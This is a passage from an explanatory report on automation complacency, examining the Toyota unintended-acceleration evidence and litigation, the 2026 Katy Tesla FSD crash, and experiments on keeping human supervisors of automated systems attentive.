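The driver evidently never touched the brake. But two seconds before the end of the recording, the engine had already sped up while the accelerator still showed as "off". The recorder stores one set of readings per second, and the signals in each set aren't exactly simultaneous. That is a more likely explanation for the mismatch than an electronic fault speeding up the engine before the driver pressed the accelerator.

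Another case is harder to interpret. The driver of a 2010 Camry said the car shot forward after they braked and shifted into drive. The recorder shows the accelerator at full for the last five readings and the brake on for the last four, while the car reached about 18 mph. A driver braking against a throttle that had opened on its own could leave the same record as one pressing both pedals. NHTSA's interpretation, that the driver pressed both, is more plausible because the accelerator's voltage kept changing, as it would under a moving foot. Firm braking should also have held the car, though the record doesn't show how firmly the driver braked.

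### Pedal errors since the Audi 5000

Regulators had reached the same explanation for other cars long before Toyota adopted the electronic throttle. The National Academies' *Review of National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Initiatives on Unintended Acceleration* describes the Audi 5000 case from the 1980s. NHTSA received 556 complaints of unintended acceleration for every 100,000 Audi 5000s, compared with an average of 28 for all cars. Investigators couldn't find any combination of failures that would open the throttle and disable the brakes at the same time without leaving physical evidence.

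The investigators still had to explain why it happened so often in Audis. The pedals and seat were positioned differently than in comparable American cars, and many of the drivers had not owned the car long. The car also had an electronic idle control that sometimes made the engine surge slightly. They suspected that these surges startled some drivers into pressing the wrong pedal. If so, an electronic fault and a driver's mistake could both have contributed to the same crash.

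A broader government study in 1989, nicknamed the Silver Book, reached similar conclusions about sudden acceleration in cars that were stopped or moving slowly. Its researchers examined ten makes of car and spent months running cruise control modules under varying heat, power supply and electrical noise. The noise caused only momentary malfunctions. The researchers blamed most of the unexplained incidents on drivers pressing the wrong pedal, and recommended more research on whether pedal layouts or unexpected engine behavior contributed.

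Some later evidence for this came from an interlock that many carmakers installed in the 1980s and 1990s, which requires the driver to press the brake before shifting out of park. Reports of unintended acceleration in parking lots and driveways then fell substantially, although the interlock doesn't change how the throttle works. The evidence is imperfect because a driver already pressing the brake could also hold the car against a genuine surge.

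NASA accepted that pedal errors cause some incidents but said that the available surveys and experiments can't show how many. Any one driver makes the error so rarely that it is hard for researchers to study in a simulator without making it artificially likely.

### Objections to the recorder evidence

Some critics doubted that Toyota's recorders and the prototype devices for reading them were accurate at all. NHTSA compared recorder data with independent instruments on a test track, read the same recorder with each of its devices, and checked the data against the physical evidence from each crash, and it found the data reliable. These checks answer the claim that the readings were generally wrong, but three better objections remain.

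The accelerator reading is the voltage from the pedal's sensors, so if two faults imitated a pressed pedal, the recorder would store a pressed pedal. The brake reading is more useful here because it comes from the switch that turns on the brake lights. In the case where a floor mat had trapped the accelerator, the brake read "on" for the whole record. An electronic fault could explain the 29 crashes with no recorded braking only if the drivers weren't braking or the brake signal failed too.

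NHTSA also chose crashes in cars whose recorders could store data from before an impact. According to NASA, the recorder in the 2005 Camry couldn't. The inspections therefore provide little information about the 2002 to 2006 Camrys, which had the highest rates of complaints and a different type of pedal sensor. This gap is probably the biggest weakness of the recorder evidence, because critics of the software studied those cars most closely.

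Finally, 40 incidents are too few to rule out a rare cause. If they were a random sample and none involved an electronic failure, the true share of electronic failures could still be as high as about 7%. That would be more than 200 of the 3,054 complaints about Toyotas. The sample wasn't random, so this is only a rough guide. The recorder data are strong evidence that pedal errors caused most of the crashes NHTSA inspected, but much weaker evidence that software never caused a crash.

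### A crash on an exit ramp

In September 2007, Jean Bookout was leaving Highway 69 in Oklahoma when her 2005 Camry ran out of control on the exit ramp and crashed. She was injured, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Bookout and Schwarz's family sued Toyota, which blamed driver error. The trial in October 2013 became the main public test of the software theory.

Michael Barr, an engineer who specializes in *embedded software*, the programs that run inside machines, testified for the plaintiffs. He and his colleagues had studied Toyota's code for about 18 months in a secure room in Maryland. *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the slides he showed the jury, describes how a small error in the computer's memory could leave the throttle open.

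The Camry's main processor runs 24 programs, called tasks, that take turns. An operating system keeps a list of which tasks should run. One task, which the court called only Task X, calculates how far the throttle should open and writes the result in memory every eight thousandths of a second. Another task reads that number and drives the throttle motor. If an error changes one bit in the operating system's list, Task X stops running, but the motor task continues to use the last number in memory. Pressing or releasing the accelerator then has no effect.

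Toyota had several layers of protection against this, but Barr argued that they had gaps in the same place:

- The software kept backup copies of many important numbers, but not of the throttle command or the operating system's list of tasks.
- All five fail-safe modes that NASA had described depended on Task X, so they stopped when it did.
- A *watchdog*, a timer that restarts a computer when its software stops responding, couldn't detect the loss of most tasks.
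- The monitoring processor could detect the loss of Task X, but only after the driver pressed or released the brake.

Barr's team tested the idea by deliberately stopping tasks in real cars. For 15 of the 24 tasks, the car failed to detect that the task had stopped in at least one test. In a test of Task X, a Camry was accelerating back to its cruise control speed of 68 mph when the engineers stopped the task. The car went past 90 mph and didn't slow down until the driver braked, about 30 seconds later. In another test, the driver was already pressing the brake when Task X stopped, and the throttle stayed open until the driver took their foot completely off the brake, which a frightened driver is unlikely to do.

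Barr also gave reasons to doubt NASA's reassurance about the software. He said Toyota had told NASA that the processor's memory had hardware to detect and correct errors, but that it had none. NASA's report lists this hardware as one of the protections. Toyota had also told NASA that the software used at most 41% of its *stack*, an area of memory for temporary data, while Barr calculated 94% before counting some functions that could use more. If the stack overflows, it can overwrite the data stored next to it, which in the Camry included the operating system's data. Barr added that NASA had never received the code for the monitoring processor.

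If Barr was right on these points, NASA judged the software too favorably. But his points don't show that an error ever occurred on the road. Barr conceded that he couldn't name with complete certainty the specific defect that caused Bookout's crash. He said Toyota's design deletes the evidence, because restarting the car clears the fault.

### Koopman on Toyota's design process

Philip Koopman, a computer engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, criticized the design more generally. He testified that a safety-critical system must not have a *single point of failure*, a part whose failure can make the whole system dangerous (District Court of Oklahoma County, *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings*, 2013). The usual solution is two computers that read the inputs independently and shut the system down if they disagree. Toyota used two chips, but they shared a component that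 converts the sensors' voltages into numbers, so one fault there could give both chips wrong readings.

Koopman also objected to running the fail-safes on the same processor as the calculations they were supposed to check. He compared this to proofreading one's own paper, where some typos always get through. He thought Toyota's engineering process was defective too, because a safe system requires a rigorous process from the beginning.

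In his slides, Barr counted more than 80,000 places where the Camry's code violated MISRA-C, a set of industry guidelines meant to prevent common errors in car software. He also said that Toyota had no system for tracking bugs and that its code reviews were inadequate. A function that calculated the throttle angle scored over 100 on a measure of complexity, and he considered any function scoring above 50 untestable.

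These criticisms are relevant to whether Toyota was careful enough, and messy code probably contains more errors than tidy code. But they are much less useful for finding out why a particular car crashed, because almost all complex software has bugs, and an expert who looks hard enough can find fault with most of it.

Later work gives good evidence for one link in Barr's argument, that a memory error can open the throttle. Hackaday's *Recreating the Stuck Throttle Problem on a Toyota* (2022) describes an engineer who aimed an electromagnetic pulse at a particular spot on a Toyota engine computer. The pulse caused a memory error that the computer didn't seem to recognize, and it eventually drove the throttle fully open until he turned the power off and on again. The experiment doesn't show how often a stray particle or a bug would do the same, because he chose the spot and repeated the pulse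 until it worked.

### Does the theory fit Bookout's crash?

In 2016, another software engineer published a detailed critique of Barr's testimony. The critic worked from the trial slides and transcript, hadn't seen Toyota's code, and disclosed that several carmakers had since become clients. The main argument is easy to check because the critic accepts Barr's description of the software and asks where Bookout's foot was when Task X supposedly stopped.

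| Driver's foot when Task X stops | Throttle command left in memory | What happens when the driver brakes |
|---|---|---|
| On the accelerator | Open | The monitoring processor notices the change and closes the throttle about 0.2 seconds later |
| On the brake | Idle | The brakes stop the car normally |
| On neither pedal | Idle | The brakes stop the car normally |

The command would be at idle in the second and third rows because Task X would have registered that the driver had released the accelerator. Moving a foot from the accelerator to the brake takes a few tenths of a second, and Task X would run dozens of times in that period.

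Bookout said she had braked to leave the highway, and Barr believed the trouble began somewhere on the ramp. So if Task X did stop, the throttle was probably at idle at the time. Losing the task at idle would have left her with a dead accelerator and working brakes.

One of Barr's two answers to this was that the monitoring processor might have failed to act. He testified that its check wasn't completely reliable but couldn't recall why, and the check had worked as designed in every test he described. It would also be irrelevant if the throttle was already at idle.

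The other version was that a second memory error had changed the throttle command to a large number. Barr told the jury that memory errors can spread. This version fits the crash better, because the monitoring processor wouldn't close the throttle if Bookout was already braking and never fully released the brake. But Barr identified no bug that would change the throttle command and no evidence that this had happened in any car. Both errors would also have to happen in one car within a short time, which is much less likely than either alone if they were independent.

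The physical evidence doesn't settle the cause. Koopman (2014), in *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety*, mentions about 150 feet of skid marks. Barr's slides cite another expert who thought the car would have stopped sooner with a closed throttle, an eyewitness who described an alert driver using the brakes, and photographs showing no sign of a trapped pedal. The skid marks show that Bookout was trying hard to stop, which counts against the idea that she was inattentive, but they don't show what, if anything, had opened the throttle.

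On October 24, 2013, the jury found against Toyota. *Toyota's killer firmware* (Dunn, 2013) describes the engine software as central to the trial. The jury was about to consider additional, punitive damages when Toyota settled for an undisclosed sum, according to a post by Barr that Benjaminson (2014) reproduced. The post also mentioned about 500 other injury cases still in the courts.

The civil jury had to decide only whether the claim was more likely true than not, and it had to choose between two explanations without a recording of the driver's actions. Its verdict is evidence that Barr and Koopman were persuasive and that Toyota's defense of its software was not, but it isn't an engineering finding about the crash. The 2016 critique seems right that Barr didn't show how Task X caused the crash, but it doesn't refute his account of the gaps in Toyota's fail-safes.

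### The National Academies review

NHTSA had asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on scientific questions, to review its work on unintended acceleration more broadly. The committee addressed a narrower question than whether the software could fail. It explained that NHTSA has to show that a defect has caused, or will probably cause, a substantial number of failures and that these failures create an unreasonable risk. The agency doesn't try to prove that a system is safe, and the committee didn't consider whether NHTSA had explored every way the electronics could go wrong.

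### What remains unproved

The two sides agree on several points. Toyota's critics accept that mats and sticking pedals caused some incidents, and Barr excluded cases with signs of either when he looked for crashes similar to Bookout's. NHTSA attributes the long, high-speed incidents to trapped pedals rather than pedal errors. NASA and Barr both thought a software fault could in principle open the throttle, but NASA searched for one and didn't find it, while Barr found weaknesses that would allow one.

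Koopman and NHTSA disagree mostly because they apply different standards. Koopman considers a car defective if it has a single point of failure, even one that never causes a crash, while NHTSA needs evidence of many failures on the road. Toyota's software could plausibly have been badly designed and still have caused few crashes or none.

Nobody has publicly identified a crash in which physical or recorded evidence shows that the electronics opened the throttle. This is evidence against a common electronic fault, since millions of these cars have been on the road for years and the faults that NASA considered most likely would have left trouble codes. It is much weaker evidence against a rare software fault, which would leave no trace after a restart. Driver error is the most likely explanation for most of the low-speed crashes, based on evidence from NASA and NHTSA. Some cases could still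 have had an electronic cause, and the 2005 Camry stored too little information to show whether Bookout's crash was one of them.

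## Whether the Toyota cases are examples of automation complacency

Parasuraman and Manzey define complacency as monitoring a machine, checking it too rarely and missing a fault as a result. The Toyota drivers fit all three parts of this definition poorly, whether their cars accelerated because of a floor mat, the wrong pedal or an electronic fault. Nobody has settled whether Toyota's software ever opened a throttle by itself, but the answer mostly doesn't affect whether these cases are examples of complacency.

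### Testing the drivers against the definition

The driver of a 2005 Camry wasn't supervising a machine in the way that the Uber operator in Tempe was. The engine computer opened the throttle when the driver pressed the pedal, and the driver felt the result of every press. If that counts as monitoring automation, so does using power steering, and the term would cover almost every driver.

Cruise control is an exception, because a driver who switches it on lets the car control its speed and has to supervise it. NASA found that a failure of Toyota's cruise control could speed the car up by only about 1.3 mph per second, and that drivers had several ways to cancel it. Barr demonstrated a more alarming fault, in which a Camry sped far past its set speed. A driver who met that fault would have been supervising the car, but would have noticed the fault without checking anything.

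It's also hard to say what the drivers should have checked more often. The dashboard doesn't show how far the throttle is open, and reports of unintended acceleration were so rare per mile driven that even Moray and Inagaki's optimal observer would almost never have looked. Checking the floor mats might have saved lives, but a mat isn't an automated system.

The drivers weren't late to notice the problem, either. Near San Diego, Saylor's brother-in-law told the dispatcher that the accelerator was stuck, which was correct but incomplete. The family knew what the car was doing but couldn't find a way to stop it in time. Complaints come only from people who noticed something, so we can't tell from them how many drivers missed a mild surge, but a surge too mild to notice isn't very dangerous.

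If complacency had played a large part, incidents should have become more common as owners got used to their cars. NASA's analysis of Camry complaints suggests the opposite. The team picked out 540 complaints that suggested a large throttle opening and weak or failed brakes. Of those that gave a mileage, 132 happened in the first 10,000 miles and 173 in the next 26,000, about half as many per mile. Part of this drop may not be real, because new owners may complain more readily and many of the newest cars hadn't yet been driven far. The drop still fits drivers getting used to unfamiliar pedals better than it fits trust that builds up over years. It doesn't fit wear in the electronics well, because fault codes from the older type of pedal sensor became more common with mileage during the warranty period.

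### A trapped pedal, a wrong pedal or an electronic fault

When a mat traps the pedal, the throttle still responds correctly to the pedal, so there is no machine error for a complacent driver to miss. The lapses in the San Diego case were the loose mat and the dealer's handling of the earlier customer's complaint, and both came before the drive. Calling them automation complacency would stretch the term to cover any failure to check anything.

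When a driver presses the wrong pedal, the car responds correctly to the driver's error. Most of these crashes began at parking speed, when the driver is steering, braking and looking for gaps, unlike the long, uneventful watch that theories of complacency describe. The driver fails to notice the position of their own foot, sometimes for several seconds, rather than a fault in the car.

Only an electronic fault would involve a machine error. The driver would still notice the surge at once, so automation complacency could apply only if they had ignored an earlier sign. That might happen because, according to NASA's findings, a runaway caused by the pedal sensors requires two faults, and the first can switch on the "check engine" light. A driver who keeps driving for months with the light on is exposed to the second fault.

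Ignoring the light looks a bit like complacency, but the light gives the driver very little information. It can mean an electrical problem in one model and a transmission problem in another. A brake failure has its own red warning light, while NASA noted that a failure of the electronic throttle turned on only the general one. NASA also cited a tire-pressure monitor manufacturer's survey in which 46% of drivers couldn't interpret the tire-pressure symbol. Drivers who ignore a light like this have seen the warning but don't understand it, so checking more often wouldn't help them. Neither NASA nor NHTSA found a car in which the second fault had followed.

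### The best case for the label

A better argument for connecting the Toyota cases with automation is that drivers now share control with software they don't understand. In 2011, NASA's human-factors specialists raised concerns about cars that could override or limit what the driver does, which they called shared control authority. Their example was a system that tracks the distance to the car ahead. Making the system brake instead of sounding a warning is a small technical change, but it means the machine is controlling the car.

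NASA wrote that operators in aviation and power plants who shared control with a machine could become confused about what it was doing, what it was trying to do and who was in charge. Some fought the automation and others gave up responsibility to it. These operators were highly trained and usually had minutes or hours to make decisions. Drivers get little training, especially for emergencies, and move between cars that behave differently, so they may not know whether a surprising movement is a malfunction or a feature. NASA thought engineers might soon have a good argument for cars that drive themselves completely, but said it would be extremely careful about cars that share the driving with a person.

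That warning was more relevant to later cars with partial automation than to the Toyotas NASA was studying, but NASA found early signs of confusion in the complaints. Some owners reported unintended acceleration when their cruise control was working normally. On a hill, cruise control increases engine power and the transmission shifts down to hold the speed, while drivers not using it tend to slow down. The owner hears the engine race, gains on nearby cars, and concludes that the car has accelerated by itself.

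Unlike most of the others who complained, these drivers were supervising a machine. But they noticed what it was doing and mistook normal behavior for a fault, which is the opposite of a complacent supervisor's mistake. In Endsley's terms, they had the information but misunderstood it.

The other part of the argument is about emergency skills. Some complaints suggested to NASA that drivers didn't know how to use the controls that could have saved them. Shifting into neutral makes the engine race but doesn't harm the car, and switching off the engine while driving doesn't lock the steering wheel. A driver who believes otherwise may hesitate to do either, and the shifter and ignition designs made both harder.

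Bainbridge's argument about fading skills applies here to some extent. Someone who drives a manual car presses the clutch at every stop, which disconnects the engine from the wheels, so they practice the response to a stuck throttle every day. Drivers of automatic cars don't get that practice. This explanation is plausible, but NASA didn't test whether drivers used to manual cars recover better from a stuck throttle, and many American drivers never had the skill to lose. Losing the skill would also be an out-of-the-loop problem, which is different from checking too rarely.

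### Whether Toyota and its regulator trusted too much

Carmakers and regulators also supervise machines, in the sense that they have to notice when a design fails on the road. Toyota may have trusted its fail-safes too much, and NHTSA may have trusted Toyota too much.

NASA's observations about regulation support part of this. The federal government required cars to store trouble codes for emissions problems, but not for failures of safety-critical systems. NASA recommended that NHTSA consider whether it needed more research, regulation or policy. NASA also thought the controls used for safety-critical functions in railroads, aerospace, the military and medicine were worth considering for cars. Nobody had set a standard for how often drivers should check the throttle, but regulators had a standard in other industries, and the rules for cars fell short of it.

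Toyota's handling of the mats and sticking pedals is a worse example of automation complacency. The company admitted misleading customers about both, so it had already noticed the problems. NHTSA closed its 2007 investigation after a recall of mats alone, two years before the San Diego crash. That looks more like complacency, since the agency accepted a fix and stopped looking. But the defect was mechanical, so NHTSA failed to supervise a manufacturer rather than an automated system.

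For the electronics, the argument for institutional complacency depends on whether the software caused crashes, which is still disputed. NHTSA asked NASA to search for a fault, but only after deaths and heavy publicity, and LaHood then announced the result with more certainty than NASA had. If the software caused crashes like Bookout's, the agency missed a fault, partly because its rules didn't require cars to record the evidence. If it never caused a crash, there was no fault to miss, and the definition doesn't apply, however lax the rules were.

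### Blaming drivers and blaming cars

Some safety advocates think the real problem is investigators' trust in computers. Koopman, who testified against Toyota in the Bookout trial, argued this in *The Ultimate Gaslight*, a podcast by the Center for Auto Safety, a US consumer group, recorded in November 2025. He said carmakers and NHTSA have blamed drivers by default for decades. He accepts that people sometimes press the wrong pedal, but thinks this is rare and that most people quickly notice and lift their foot.

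Koopman mainly argues that a car's data show what its computer registered, which may not match what the driver's foot did. He understands the law to presume that the computer is right unless the driver can prove otherwise, and he said some drivers have faced trial or jail based on such data. This is a serious concern even if most of the data are accurate. Barr's team built its case on long access to Toyota's code, which an ordinary driver accused of a crime doesn't have.

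Koopman also disputes the usual account of the Audi 5000. He says the engineering part of the government's report documented a defect that could accelerate the car at 0.3g, nearly the most the engine could produce, with no input from the driver. A few startled drivers then hit the wrong pedal. At 0.3g, a car covers about 19 feet from rest in two seconds, so in a parking lot it may hit something before the driver can correct the mistake. Koopman thinks it is wrong to say that the driver caused such a crash.

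The National Academies described the Audi's surges as slight, which would make the driver's mistake a larger part of the cause. But Koopman is right that an investigator who records only "pedal error" leaves out the event that triggered it. Regulators need to know about both to prevent these crashes.

He is less convincing when he argues that the evidence for driver error all leads back to the Audi report. In a legal proceeding he worked on, he traced the reports that manufacturers cited and found that each relied on an earlier one, ending with Audi. But NHTSA's inspections of Toyota's recorders didn't depend on those reports. He also recalled a NHTSA survey of about a thousand crashes in which only one involved a pedal error. That survey covered crashes of all kinds, so it is weak evidence of how often pedal errors explain the rare crashes in which a car surges forward.

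The opposite view reached a wide audience in 2016 through *Revisionist History*, a podcast by the journalist Malcolm Gladwell. He described the Toyota affair as a media circus driven by embarrassed drivers, regulators and lawyers who didn't understand cars. Jalopnik's *Cars Won't Be Fully Safe Until All Drivers Understand Them* (2016), whose writer was a guest on the episode, went further and claimed that the cause was now known to be "almost entirely human error".

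The recorder evidence supports Gladwell on most of the low-speed crashes that NHTSA inspected, but not on the worst crashes, because the five deaths that NHTSA confirmed probably all involved a trapped pedal.

The Jalopnik article links the Toyota drivers to people who trust Tesla's Autopilot too much, such as a driver in a fatal 2016 crash who was reportedly watching a portable DVD player. The comparison doesn't work well, because neither Gladwell's account nor Koopman's makes the Toyota drivers complacent. If Gladwell is right, they blamed a car that was working, so they trusted it too little. Koopman's complaint is that investigators trusted too much.

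### The crash in Katy, Texas

A recent crash involved both partial automation and an accelerator pressed to the floor. On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, near Houston, and hit a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The 44-year-old driver, who was delivering food for DoorDash, told investigators that the car had been driving itself. He was using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a form of partial automation that can also make turns.

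The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report released on July 15, describes FSD as engaged at the time of the crash. But the car's data indicate that the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%, and the car was going over 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. A Tesla executive had already given the speed as 73 mph and written that the pedal was still down after the crash, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

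The driver and Tesla may therefore both be partly right. Covering Katy's *Tesla Driver Charged With Manslaughter After Fatal Crash Into Katy Home* quotes a sheriff's investigator as saying that a driver who presses the accelerator takes over the speed, while FSD keeps steering and controlling the route. NASA warned about this kind of shared control.

According to the same article, the driver first said that the last thing he remembered was driving on Highway 6 with FSD on. He told paramedics that he remembered changing the music and looking at the navigation screen, and then nothing until after the crash. He also said he had "passed out". Hospital tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or common street drugs.

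According to the prosecutors, he pressed the accelerator as the car approached a stop sign, which took it through the intersection. Soon after, FSD signaled a left turn toward his next delivery and began to steer. He pressed the accelerator again, the steering wheel straightened, and the car continued toward the end of the street. The pedal was fully down for about six seconds, and he never braked in the final minute. Investigators found no mechanical failure, stuck pedal or floor mat interference. His phone contained searches from the preceding weeks, such as "Tesla fsd too timid".

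Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter on July 1, alleging that he recklessly overrode the system. As of July 2026, he was in jail on a $150,000 bond and had not entered a plea, according to WHIO's *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026). His next court date was August 10. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause of the crash, and NHTSA had opened its own investigation.

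The searches could explain why he would hurry the car past a stop sign, but they are much weaker evidence that he meant to hold the pedal down for six seconds on a street that was about to end. A faint may not show up in later tests, but prosecutors say he pressed the pedal gradually harder, which seems more likely if he was awake. He may have thought he was braking, although nothing in his account suggests it.

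It's also unclear why the steering wheel straightened. If the accelerator affects only the speed, FSD should have kept trying to turn left. The car may have been going too fast for the turn, or the driver may have moved the wheel.

The woman's family has sued both Tesla and the driver. Fox 26 Houston's *Katy Tesla crash* (2026) reports that the family alleges either that the system failed to recognize the end of the street or that the car had "sudden unintended acceleration". Koopman's objection to pedal data applies here too. But the inspections found no defect, and the family would need to explain why a fault began just as the car started to turn.

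The Katy driver meets more of the definition of complacency than the Toyota drivers do. He was supervising automation, and ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026) reports that FSD had taken him to several delivery stops without problems before the crash. He says he was paying attention to the music and the screen. But the evidence so far suggests there was no machine error for him to miss, because FSD was trying to make the correct turn.

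| Crash | Was the driver supervising automation? | What went wrong | What the driver failed to notice in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Antonio, 2024 | Yes | The car didn't respond to a stopped Honda | The Honda, and that the car wasn't braking for it |
| San Diego, 2009 | No | A mat held the accelerator down | Nothing about the acceleration; he couldn't stop it |
| Typical low-speed Toyota crash, on NHTSA's account | No | The driver pressed the accelerator instead of the brake | The position of their own foot |
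| Katy, 2026, on the evidence so far | Yes | The accelerator went to the floor | Possibly his own foot, unless he pressed it on purpose |

People can catch a machine's error by looking at the road or an instrument, but they catch their own errors mainly by comparing what they meant to do with what happened, and automation can interfere with that. A Toyota driver whose car surges knows that only their foot is supposed to control the speed, so they have some reason to suspect their foot. A driver using FSD may assume that the machine is responsible for any change in speed. If the Katy driver did press the pedal by mistake, believing that the car was driving itself could have made him slower to realize it. That would be confusion about who was in control, similar to the Asiana crew's belief that their autothrottle was holding the speed.

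In September 2026 Tesla began releasing a feature that can switch FSD back on if the driver seems inattentive or appears to have turned it off by accident. Teslarati's *Watch Tesla's "guardian angel" FSD feature take over for collision evasion* (2026) reports that the accelerator then stops working, light braking doesn't cancel the maneuver, and the driver has to turn the wheel firmly to take back control. This could save a driver whose foot is on the wrong pedal. But a driver who doesn't know the car has taken over might well report the disabled accelerator and seemingly unresponsive brake as a fault.

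## Tests of ways to keep supervisors attentive

Supervisors neglect a reliable machine partly because neglecting it usually has no consequences for them. Researchers have tried to keep supervisors attentive in several ways, such as staging failures during training or giving them back some of the work. Most tests took place in laboratories and lasted a few hours. Cars are the main exception, because manufacturers have already installed cameras and alarms in many drivers' cars.

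### More practice

In experiments covered by Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, up to 60 minutes of practice made no difference to complacency. Practice should make the other tasks easier, leaving more attention for the machine. But an hour with a machine that works also gives people more reason to trust it, which would explain the result if trust draws attention away.

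Trainers can also teach people how to divide their attention. Trainees concentrate on one task for a while, then on another, and learn how much each one suffers when they neglect it. In 1994, Daniel Gopher and colleagues reported that Israeli Air Force cadets who had trained this way on a computer game later performed better in real flights than cadets who hadn't. Such a carryover from the laboratory is rare in this field, but the cadets were learning to fly, not to supervise an autopilot. A supervisor could learn to divide attention well and still decide that the automated task doesn't need any.

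### Letting people see the machine fail

Another approach is to make the machine fail during training. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), 23 engineering students looked after a simulated spacecraft's air supply. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. The students could check the aid's output by clicking on gauges and graphs.

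The researchers warned every student that the aid could fail. For half of them, the aid also failed to report two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter told them afterwards which faults they had missed. All the students then worked for 100 minutes, during which the aid failed to report two faults and then misdiagnosed another.

| | Warning only | Warning and two silent failures in training |
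|---|---|---|
| Missed the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The difference at the first missed alarm is very large, although it comes from only about ten people in each group. Students who hadn't experienced failures in training caught up after one failure, so the trained students had learned early what they would have learned anyway from their first real failure. That is valuable in jobs where the first failure can kill someone. The trained students also checked the gauges more, making about 19 clicks a minute before a fault compared with 14. However, students who caught the first silent fault hadn't shown significantly less complacency beforehand than those who missed it, so extra checking may not be the whole explanation.

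The training didn't help people catch wrong diagnoses. In an earlier experiment by the same group, the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training, and people then checked its diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't look for faults more when it reported none. People seem to learn which part of a machine is unreliable and keep trusting the rest. This may be why a drift into the next lane did so little to prepare Volvo's test drivers for the garbage bag.

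Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, ran a larger test of wrong diagnoses with 88 students. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session and gave everyone one at the end. Two of the 44 students who had received an early wrong diagnosis followed the final one, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. Whether the aid had been right 5 or 20 times in between made no detectable difference.

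Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had first looked at everything they needed to reject it. Four of these five seem not to have fully taken in what they saw. A rule that supervisors must open every relevant screen before accepting an answer would not have helped them.

In that experiment, at most about two hours passed between the early failure and the test, so it can't show whether the effect lasts for months. Airline pilots regularly practice equipment failures in simulators, partly for this reason. Nearly all of them do this, so there is no comparable group without the training, and it is hard to say how much the training improves their monitoring.

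### Giving the task back

If people watch badly because they have nothing to do, giving them the task back from time to time might help. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996), using the same kind of flight simulation as the 1993 experiment. Some people left the engine gauges to the computer for 40 minutes, took them over for 10 minutes, and then gave them back.

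Before some people did the task by hand, everyone had detected few of the computer's failures. Once the computer took over again, those people detected significantly more failures than the people who had only watched. The result was similar when the computer returned the task only to people who had been monitoring badly, which spares the others an interruption.

Some researchers have tried to detect inattention from brain activity. In Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues' *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, 40 students wore electrodes that measured the ratio of fast brain waves to slower ones, a rough sign of engagement. For half of them, a computer used this ratio to decide when to switch the steering task between automatic and manual. Each of the others got the same schedule of switches as a partner in the first group, regardless of their own brain activity.

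The brain signals didn't improve performance on any task, and they improved situation awareness only among people who had scored high on a questionnaire about complacency. With only about five people in each combination of conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The computer also gave people back the steering, but the task they tend to neglect is watching the gauges. In a second experiment, students pressed a button whenever they wanted 10 seconds of automatic steering. They managed their fuel worse and reported a higher workload than partners whose steering became automatic at the same times without their choosing it, probably because deciding when to press the button was one more task.

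*Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the aim of adaptive automation as keeping a person's workload within a "proper" band, neither too high nor too low. It lists Bailey and colleagues among the studies that report benefits, which overstates their results. Outside the laboratory, designers also have to make sure that people know when they have the task. None of the Eastern crew near Miami knew that their autopilot had disengaged and that they were, in effect, flying by hand.

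### Showing what the machine is doing

A display can help supervisors understand a failure quickly, even if they weren't watching closely beforehand. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes a test with 48 people with air traffic control experience. A computer aid recommended maneuvers to keep aircraft apart. After several rounds of perfect advice, it recommended a maneuver that would have sent one aircraft into the path of another.

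Ordinary radar displays show traffic from above, which makes conflicts between climbing and descending aircraft hard to see. Half of the controllers had an extra display showing the aircraft from the side. When the automated aid first failed, controllers without the extra display did much worse than usual, and having it removed a large part of that loss. It also slightly improved results when the aid was right. This supports giving supervisors the raw data that a machine works from. It is weaker evidence about displays that explain the machine's reasoning, because the extra display gave controllers altitude information that they would have found useful with no aid at all.

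A machine can also display its confidence. In 2006, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter gave pilots in a simulator an aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Pilots who could see its confidence rise and fall stalled less often than those who knew only its overall reliability. In a driving simulator, Tove Helldin and colleagues (2013) found that drivers who could see how uncertain the car was took over faster when they had to, but spent less time looking at the road. Looking away more is sensible if the car always detects its own uncertainty, but the Ford in San Antonio gave its driver no specific warning about the Honda.

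### Planting faults

Many airports test baggage screeners on the job with software called threat image projection, which inserts pictures of weapons or bombs into X-ray images of real bags. Screeners find out immediately whether they caught each one. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea to at least 1964, when the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed adding artificial signals for radar operators and industrial inspectors.

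People miss more targets when targets are rare. Training cannot solve this problem, but inserted images address it by making targets more common without making airports more dangerous. FMLink's *Training with repeated rare events could improve security screening* (2013) describes an experiment in which people watched simulated security cameras for two hours and missed about 45% of threats when only two appeared.

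Planted images also give managers a detection rate, which most other supervisory jobs lack. The rate may overstate how well screeners do, because some inserted images look artificial and are easier to find. It also can't show how many real bombs screeners would catch, since real bombs almost never come through. Screeners search the images themselves, so the method is better tested as a remedy for poor vigilance than for trusting a machine too much.

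Planting errors could still work well for checking AI output. A hospital could add a few wrong diagnoses to the ones its doctors review, and a software company could plant bugs in AI-written code, provided that someone removes every planted error before it does harm. In the programming experiment described earlier, people fixed more silent defects after seeing which ones they had missed. The method is much less suitable for cars, because steering toward a barrier to test whether the driver notices would be dangerous.

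*Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that EU rules also limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of watching at a time, although researchers know little about how screeners' performance changes over a session.

### Cameras, alerts and lockouts in cars

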